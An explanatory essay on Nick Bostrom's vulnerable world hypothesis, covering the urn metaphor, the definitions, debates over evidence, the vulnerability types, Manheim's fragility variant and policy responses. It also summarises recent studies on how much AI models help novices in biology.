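# Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

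## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim, and can it be tested?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at preventing crime and settling conflicts between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, circulated the idea as a working paper in 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019 as *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still think surveillance is a bad idea, although several news outlets reported it as a call for total surveillance.

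Bostrom pictures human creativity as an urn from which people draw balls, each one a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". European ships and weapons do not qualify, because the indigenous societies they ruined in the Americas and Australia had not invented them. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom puts down to luck, since he sees little sign of careful technology policy. He also points out that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

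The worry behind Bostrom's hypothesis is older than the hypothesis itself. On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords, "Is it possible for a scientific society to continue to exist", or must it destroy itself (Hansard, 1945)? He expected atomic bombs to become cheaper and more destructive, and he foresaw that one might be used to set off a much larger explosion by fusing hydrogen. He thought paper bans were useless, because a state that really meant to fight would lose more by obeying one than by breaking it. The next speaker, Viscount Maugham, thought it impossible to guard against every future invention and wanted to deal only with the secrets already known. The *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, calls Russell's speech arguably an early expression of Bostrom's idea. Following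 the philosopher Toby Ord, it explains that Russell spoke only of nuclear war because nobody then knew of another technology that could do so much harm. Bostrom also considers inventions that nobody has made yet, which Maugham had set aside.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history that begins with a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass, and he asks what Szilard would do once he realized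 this.

Szilard tries secrecy, but few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. Meanwhile, an inventive student can soon do what took genius in 1933. So Szilard recruits Einstein and they write to President Roosevelt, as they did in real life. The real government responded by building the bomb. In the altered history, Roosevelt somehow bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, without being able to tell the public why. Universities close their physics departments. The students and professors they expel speculate about the reason, and some guess right. One tells a friend to show off, another publishes because he thinks the ban is wrong, and scientists abroad work it out for themselves. Bostrom notes that where many people can each act alone, the probability that somebody acts approaches one as their number grows. If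 300 physicists each had an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing, the secret would get out with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

The government might go after the ingredients instead. No civilization can give up metal, but the government could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes. After a few nuclear explosions there would probably be the political will to try, but shards of glass would lie about for decades and people would hide batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities, the inhabitants of others flee, and the authorities enforce the bans with paid informants, raids on private homes and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic one, order collapses into nuclear civil wars, which may end only when nobody can put together another bomb. Even then people remember how to make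 one, and the danger returns as soon as they relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

Every step here is a guess about how people would behave, and some of the guesses may be too gloomy. The story is meant to show how much depended on a fact of nature that nobody chose and nobody in 1933 could have known, not to argue that such a bomb could exist. Had that fact been different, the same scientists and governments could have ended in ruin while acting no less sensibly. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 if bought as electricity, and he puts the cost of one modern American thermonuclear bomb at only about $8,000 per kilotonne. The obstacle to building bombs was the scarcity of fissile material rather than the energy required, and that scarcity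 made it possible for treaties and export controls to restrict access.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Bostrom generalizes from the story, claiming that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, he claims that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire a "set of capabilities" that makes the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough away from its present state.

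Bostrom calls the world's present state the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially where vital security interests are at stake. The third is diversity of motive. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

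Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom uses the word more broadly, to include the disorder that remains within states. Well-run countries try hard to prevent murder, but murders still happen. Societies can tolerate this as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

Bostrom attaches no number to "extremely likely", but his looser statement of the idea says "almost certainly", which suggests a high threshold. A single technology with a one-in-five chance of causing devastation would not make the hypothesis true, though a long enough series of them might. The probability is also conditional on technological development continuing and the world staying semi-anarchic, and Bostrom gives no date. The "set of capabilities" may consist of inventions that are harmless individually but ruinous together, which the image of one black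 ball tends to hide.

By contrast, Bostrom defines "devastation" precisely, as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (roughly 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. The First World War, the Spanish Flu and the Second World War combined killed less than half that share of humanity. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and most of that loss was recovered within the decade. No twentieth-century catastrophe therefore came close to Bostrom's threshold, though the threshold is itself far short of extinction.

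Bostrom sets the threshold for disaster below extinction because a lesser disaster could still make staying in the semi-anarchic condition bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Even people who deeply distrust government surveillance, he suggests, would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He also describes a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, on which the default outcome at some level of technology is human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. That claim is much stronger, and evidence for the ordinary version need not support it. Summaries often conflate the two by describing black balls as inventions that wipe out the species.

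Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough that a scientific idea, a form of organization or an ideology could in principle be a black ball. Vulnerabilities can also open and close. The one in the story opens when somebody discovers the easy bomb, and it closes if an affordable defence appears or people lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because its "unless" clause allows for what Bostrom calls stabilization, a change in the semi-anarchic condition large enough to keep a given vulnerability from ending in catastrophe.

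### What could count as evidence

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but writes that it would seem to him unreasonable "to be at all confident that VWH is false". A commenter on the forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as writing that the strength of the case for comprehensive surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true.

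Nielsen offers a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is roughly that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He deliberately does not define it as the plain denial of Bostrom's claim. A world with even odds of ruin would make Bostrom's hypothesis false, but nobody would call it friendly. Nielsen thinks of the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, but that isn't quite right, because he writes of civilization being "extinguished" where Bostrom requires only devastation. Both would be true if some future weapon were all but certain to kill a fifth of humanity and nothing worse ever came along. The rival is still a useful comparison because it states what many people assume without argument. Nielsen says he implicitly believed it for most of his life.

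Neither claim is testable in the usual sense. Someone could refute the friendly view by inventing a cheap device that kills everyone, but as Nielsen remarks, even that would not show that the disaster had been near-inevitable. No run of white balls, however long, could refute Bostrom's claim, because it covers every technology that humanity might ever reach. An invention's destructive power also depends on its surroundings; fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with building codes and a fire brigade.

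The record so far may still shift the odds, and Robert Harling's *A toy model for technological existential risk* (2020) estimates by how much. Harling took the urn literally, defined a black ball as an extinction-level technology, and applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. After n draws with no black ball, the rule gives the chance of at least one in the next m draws as m/(n + m + 1). The result depends heavily on what counts as a draw. If humanity has drawn once a year for 10,000 years, the risk over the next century is about 1 per cent. If only the last 250 years count, it is about 28 per cent. With one draw for each year of each person's life since 1750, it is 62 per cent, and with one per billion dollars of output, 90 per cent. Harling says the model shouldn't be taken too literally. It also cannot settle whether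 the urn holds a black ball at all, because the rule assumes from the start that every proportion of black balls is equally likely, which gives essentially no weight to the proportion being exactly zero. The astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects random drawing as a picture of invention.

A commenter on Harling's post raised a different difficulty. If a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count it, so our survival may prove nothing. Teruji Thomas (2024) argues against this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In his model, each generation faces a fixed chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has some chance of ending all life. Survivors looking back over many generations can treat the observed frequency of eruptions as a good guide to the true one, because having survived so long is evidence that the rate is low. That seems right, and Bostrom's threshold further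 reduces the difficulty, since most devastations as he defines them would leave billions of witnesses. But Thomas assumes that the chance stays the same from one generation to the next, and the dispute about inventions is over whether future draws will resemble past ones.

A blunter reply to Bostrom is that if ruin were easy, it would have happened by now. People have used this argument against ice-nine, the fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. If ice-nine were possible, they argue, some water would have formed it by chance over billions of years, and the oceans would no longer be liquid. Nielsen grants that this argument has some force against accidents, but thinks it has much less against people who know what they are looking for. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that chance has tried only an infinitesimal fraction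 of them, whereas somebody who understood water deeply could go straight to the dangerous ones. He does not think ice-nine is likely, but he argues that new weapons come from directed search, and that four billion years without an atomic bomb on Earth would have been a poor reason to expect none in 1945.

He also describes a planet where the hypothesis would be true and nobody would suspect it. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand is made of magnesium grains coated in a thin, inert layer of magnesium oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium catches and burns hot enough to break apart the surrounding carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen and spreads the fire across the planet. Until then, the inhabitants had a perfect safety record only because they knew too little chemistry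 to start a fire. Nielsen admits he made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. A full calculation would also have to explain why no meteorite or lightning bolt had already started the fire. The example only needs to be coherent, and it shows that a vulnerable world can seem safe to its inhabitants, though it gives no reason to think that Earth is vulnerable.

Even where no test is possible, people can still judge plausibility, and knowledge can improve those judgements. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and who said of the atomic bomb that it "will never go off". The idea that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city if brought together fast enough seems absurd until one knows a good deal of physics. Knowledge can also count against a particular candidate technology. In the expert survey *The Probability of Vacuum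 Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), 11 of 20 respondents gave a zero chance that any technology, however advanced, could make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state. Nobody yet knows of what Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. People's hunches about whether one exists seem to follow their training. Nielsen observes that physicists and chemists, who have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results, tend to take nature's capacity for surprise more seriously than economists do. He rightly finds this an unsatisfactory basis for an opinion.

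More recently, Nielsen (2026) argued in *Which Future?* that true or false is "not the best framing" and that one should ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900, on his account, the great powers could cause enormous carnage but could not threaten the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, by spending a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026 bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. This version gives up Bostrom's sharp line between a world that ordinary responses can save and one that they cannot, but it lets people estimate, for each technology, how much money and skill a given amount of destruction takes and how many people have both.

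## What kinds of invention could devastate civilization?

The most obvious black ball is a bomb that anyone could make, but Bostrom thinks a technology could ruin civilization even if only governments controlled it, or if everyone using it meant well. He sorts the possibilities into four types by who does the damage and why.

### Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The more damage one attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still qualify. Bostrom illustrates this with two variations on easy nukes. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive that, so it might not qualify. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort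 produces a biological agent that kills billions in a single release, which qualifies because only one group has to succeed. Bostrom expects that some group would do so within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. As an illustration, one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If one in twenty of them each destroyed a city, 400 cities would be lost without any coordination between the attackers. The deaths alone would reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population only if about 3 million people died per city, which is conceivable with hydrogen bombs in very large cities but not with a bomb like the one dropped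 on Hiroshima. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Bostrom's closest thing to evidence is malicious hacking, where people have already disabled city services for ransom, though he accepts that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

In a 2018 blog post on Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questioned a common warning in the technology world that small groups could do more and more harm with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computers. He had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality rose faster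 than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is a good objection to the claim that the world is visibly becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom, who, as Hanson acknowledges, doesn't claim that the world is vulnerable. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, nobody could have predicted it from a graph of how many people one person could kill. Still, anyone who thinks a particular technology is making small groups more dangerous now ought to be able to measure the effect, and several teams have recently tried to do so for AI.

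### Is AI making small groups more dangerous?

The largest public laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices found no clear effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and there were signs of one. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled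 estimate made afterwards put its success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One of the researchers, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says the result surprised many experts.

AI made a much larger difference on tasks that required only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the study had just 57 participants. But the AI models often scored higher by themselves than the novices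 did with their help, so the novices could have gotten more out of them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

One explanation for the gap between the two results is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models' bad advice also contributed. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) finished the task. From the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out that only 29 had used a combination and method that could succeed, which raises the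 success rate at the bench to as much as 41 per cent. That figure may be too high for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly were probably more capable. More importantly, models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models can help a novice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience to keep people safe.

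Anthropic reports that within a year its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them on a test of virology troubleshooting. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design from start to finish. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly run specialist biological design software. This gives more people access to the software and lets experts test far more designs. Both changes matter for a Type-1 vulnerability, since wider access makes destruction easier and testing more designs could make it worse.

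There is evidence that AI has been misused for cyberattacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The group penetrated a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, so the case shows little about lone attackers. A year later, the Associated Press reported, the company said that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that even individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic was describing its most notable cases, not typical ones, and nothing in these accounts comes anywhere near killing 15 per cent of humanity.

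Hanson could therefore still say that nobody has shown that small groups are doing more damage over time. Researchers have shown that novices can now get help that used to require an expert, but nobody knows how much harm will follow. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

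### Type-2a: powerful actors gain from destructive acts

In a Type-2a world, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have ordinary incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", a version of the Cold War in which whoever attacked first could expect to survive.

Nuclear strategists widely believe that the real Cold War became more stable once both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack, as they could by the mid-1960s. Until then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines helped most, because an attacker could not expect to find and sink them all. Keeping bombers permanently in the air was expensive and increased the risk of accidents, and a large enough force of missiles in hardened silos would threaten the other side with a first strike. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines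 are easy to track, one nuclear explosion can destroy other weapons over a much wider area, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond.

A simple calculation (not Bostrom's) shows why fear alone could start a war when a first strike can disarm the enemy. Suppose a country would lose D if it were attacked, c if it struck first, and nothing if there were peace. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability p, striking first is better whenever p is greater than c/D. When the rival can retaliate in full, c is about as large as D, so striking first makes sense only if an attack is nearly certain. If a first strike would disarm the rival and c is only a tenth of D, any suspicion above 10 per cent is enough. Each side also knows that the other can do the same calculation, which gives both more reason to be suspicious.

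Scholars disagree about how likely nuclear war was during the Cold War. Bostrom cites one estimate that the chance of avoiding it was below 50 per cent, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the danger was always very low. Submarines may also have been less safe from attack than people assumed. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a time when the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and "know exactly where they were". New technology could make a first strike tempting again. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a state with truly effective missile defences could strike without fear of retaliation, and that a rival who saw this coming might attack first.

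In a note, Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could be a real Type-2a case. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. This stretches the category a good deal, because the developer doesn't want destruction and gains only from taking a risk that endangers everyone. But the incentive problem is much the same as in a nuclear crisis, since a developer that holds back alone may let a more reckless one win.

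### Type-2b: many small harms add up

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which no single government or company could cause the devastation alone. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faces a temperature rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper, clean energy harder to develop, and the warming barely noticeable until it suddenly accelerates.

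In a Type-2b vulnerability, unlike Type-2a, no single decision is destructive enough to matter. In both types, ordinary motives such as money, convenience or self-protection are enough to cause the disaster. Cars would not warm the planet if only one driver in a million drove, whereas one person in a million could be enough to cause a Type-1 catastrophe.

Bostrom concedes that his example is a little far-fetched. Carbon dioxide was at about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, roughly ten times today's level, and complex life might never have evolved if the climate were so sensitive to it. As a more realistic alternative, he offers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that are powerful greenhouse gases and hardly occur in nature. Governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol because they destroy the ozone layer. If industry had needed them on a far greater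 scale, and if their effect on the climate had been dramatic but delayed, phasing them out might have been much harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a case that doesn't require changing any facts of nature. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, their heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C. By their figures, that would take roughly 5,000 times as much energy as people produce today, so the danger is remote, but switching to clean energy would not prevent it.

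### Type-0: a hidden risk

Bostrom numbers this type of disaster zero because it needs no ill-intentioned people. A technology carries an unrecognized risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in Earth's history and might set off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. They indicated that this would not happen, and the first nuclear test confirmed it in 1945. In a report dated a year after the test, the physicists still called further work on the subject "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

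In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most, but it yielded 15, about a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react, but the other contributed even more energy. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for an imagined history in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and the scientists of 1945 overlooked this as easily as their successors overlooked the lithium reaction.

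Castle Bravissimo is an awkward example of a Type-0 vulnerability. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. The disaster would then be partly Type-2a, because rivalry would have pushed them into a gamble they disliked. Bostrom therefore reserves Type-0 for cases of bad luck, in which even perfectly coordinated people would have gone ahead because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

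Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario fits this better. A particle physics experiment starts a chain reaction that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the Earth. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but the calculation could contain a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the calculated risk is one in a billion, that one such calculation in a thousand is seriously flawed, and that the true risk in a flawed case is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Bostrom admits that even this case isn't a perfect fit, because national prestige influences which experiments governments fund.

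The physicist Adrian Kent criticized the actual safety assessments in 2000. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. An assurance that the chance of destroying the Earth is at most 2 in 100,000 still allows for an expected loss of up to about 100,000 people now living, though the true risk may be lower. Kent also warns against basing decisions on every far-fetched catastrophe with a minuscule probability.

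### Collapse without a black ball

All four types involve a technology that could cause ruin in an identifiable way. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim proposes a fifth possibility, that white and gray balls could bring down civilization just by accumulating. He suggests that if technology keeps developing, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

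His basic model is a system that fails if any of its parts fails. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). A system of 50 parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, has about a 39 per cent chance of failing. A family farm once needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could borrow from the neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and its neighbours depend on the same ones. Companies often don't know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory.

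For fragility to lead to collapse, Manheim also requires that people cannot go back to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up far beyond what anyone could repair, and that the failures that do come spread or strike many systems at once. Moderate spending on safety could make things worse, because it prevents small breakdowns that would have served as warnings. He says the hypothesis fails if new technologies start to favour robustness in every critical field, if resources become so abundant that backups are cheap, or if people get much better at finding weak points in advance. Any of these could happen. His real examples, such as the paint shortage, are very far from the end of civilization and show only that hidden dependence is common.

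Bostrom may not need a fifth type to cover fragility. Manheim compares fragility to climate change, since each company saves money by cutting its reserves and slightly raises the risk for everyone else. That closely matches Type-2b. Where nobody can see the weakness, there is also some of the bad luck of Type-0. Manheim describes no single devastating invention, but Bostrom's formal definition doesn't require one, although his urn metaphor does.

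### If invention speeds up

Bostrom's types also leave out how fast the inventions arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They argue that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans. Once AI does an amount of research comparable to what humans do, research would speed up enormously.

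They illustrate this by replaying the last century at ten times the speed. The first bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. History would turn out the same if everything sped up equally, but people don't think or negotiate any faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

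The dangers MacAskill and Moorhouse list fall under more than one of Bostrom's types. Cheaper biological engineering could give more people access to weapons, and enough insect-sized lethal drones to kill everyone on Earth could fit in a large aircraft hangar. A much larger industrial base could build much larger nuclear arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would rise significantly and stay high for many years, but they give no figure.

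Technology can also protect people, and they recommend germ-killing ultraviolet lighting, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for tracking new diseases. But AI would not speed up all work equally. They expect the fastest progress in fields that advance through reasoning and simulation, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time. Installing lights in millions of buildings is also slow, so such a defence could arrive years after the weapon it is meant to counter unless somebody starts well beforehand.

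## Why does Bostrom turn to policing and global governance?

Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance by elimination. On his hypothesis, devastation is the default only while technology keeps developing and the world stays semi-anarchic, so changing either condition might prevent it. He considers four ways to stabilize the world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He wants general protection, meaning the ability to cope even with a black ball nobody had foreseen, and he thinks the first two can't provide it.

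### Restricting technology

Halting technological progress altogether would require people almost everywhere in the world to stop inventing. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic. He also thinks that achieving it would be an existential catastrophe in its own right, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

Bostrom is much more favourable to giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes bomb material easier to produce, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that. Ideally, he writes, enriching uranium would become harder and more expensive.

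Biologists have recently tried this kind of restraint with mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. These bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, and multiply unchecked. A group of 38 researchers warned of this in December 2024. The ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away at the time, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the group included people who had won a $3 million grant in 2019 to build mirror cells. After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the signatories, writing in Think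 Global Health, say they know of no scientist who still has creating mirror life as a long-term goal.

That is an impressive result, given that Bostrom describes scientists' earlier attempts at self-censorship as half-hearted and ineffectual. But it was a fairly easy case, since researchers can study mirror-image molecules for use in drugs without making a living organism. The ability to make one is also getting closer. The United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, concluded in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts and that further progress could allow more people to attempt the rest. The signatories themselves say self-restraint is not enough, because it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a determined bad actor once the technology exists.

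Even so, a delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, is based on this idea. It makes sense even if everything that can be invented eventually will be, because a vaccine is much more useful before an epidemic than after it. Bostrom advises against working on bioweapons or on any form of geoengineering that would let one person drastically change the climate. He would speed up the monitoring of disease outbreaks and the detection of secret weapons programmes. If a scientist says that somebody else will make the discovery anyway, Bostrom replies that, if this were strictly true, the scientist's work would be a waste of time and should stop for that reason. If the work brings the discovery forward by even a month, that month could matter when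 the technology is dangerous and the defence isn't ready.

All this requires some idea of what is dangerous, but in the original urn the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore gives the balls textures that hint at their colour, and joins some of them with elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also replaces the single careful hand with a "throng of scuffling prospectors" reaching in for gold, glory and citations.

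Differential development cannot help for long if destruction keeps its advantage over defence no matter how far technology advances. Institutions can also delay a defence that works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an American Covid vaccine whose makers had to wait almost a month after their trial results for a key meeting on emergency approval, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings 15 days in advance.

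### Finding the black balls and paying for defences

Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on technology policy too quickly. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to others. Researchers would use the map to identify dangerous technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", in advance so that people could avoid developing them. Ćirković makes fun of Bostrom's remark that giving up technology "in its general form" looks "exceedingly unpromising". He says someone who knows nothing about cars could say the same about repairing one, since it has tens of thousands of parts. The sensible response is to find a mechanic, who has a rough mental map of what the parts do and which tend to fail. He thinks it would be absurd to replace every part or to demand that the manufacturer monitor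 all of them continuously.

The joke is a little unfair, because Bostrom dismissed only a general halt and supports limited ones. The analogy is also imperfect, because mechanics know which parts fail from the many cars that have already broken down, and nobody has ever seen a black ball.

Ćirković anticipates the objection that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map, especially as an invention that nobody has predicted probably has only loose connections to existing knowledge. He answers that people have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof is on the sceptic. But Wright's mistake also supports the objection, because mapping possible technologies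 requires forecasting what they will do, and Wright couldn't do that for aircraft even a few decades ahead, though he knew as much about them as anyone alive.

Mirror bacteria support Ćirković's argument better than his own examples do, because biologists recognized the danger years in advance by reasoning from known chemistry. A partial map of such dangers therefore seems achievable. Publishing it might be unwise, since it would show attackers where to look, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk in this way. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a crude bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design.

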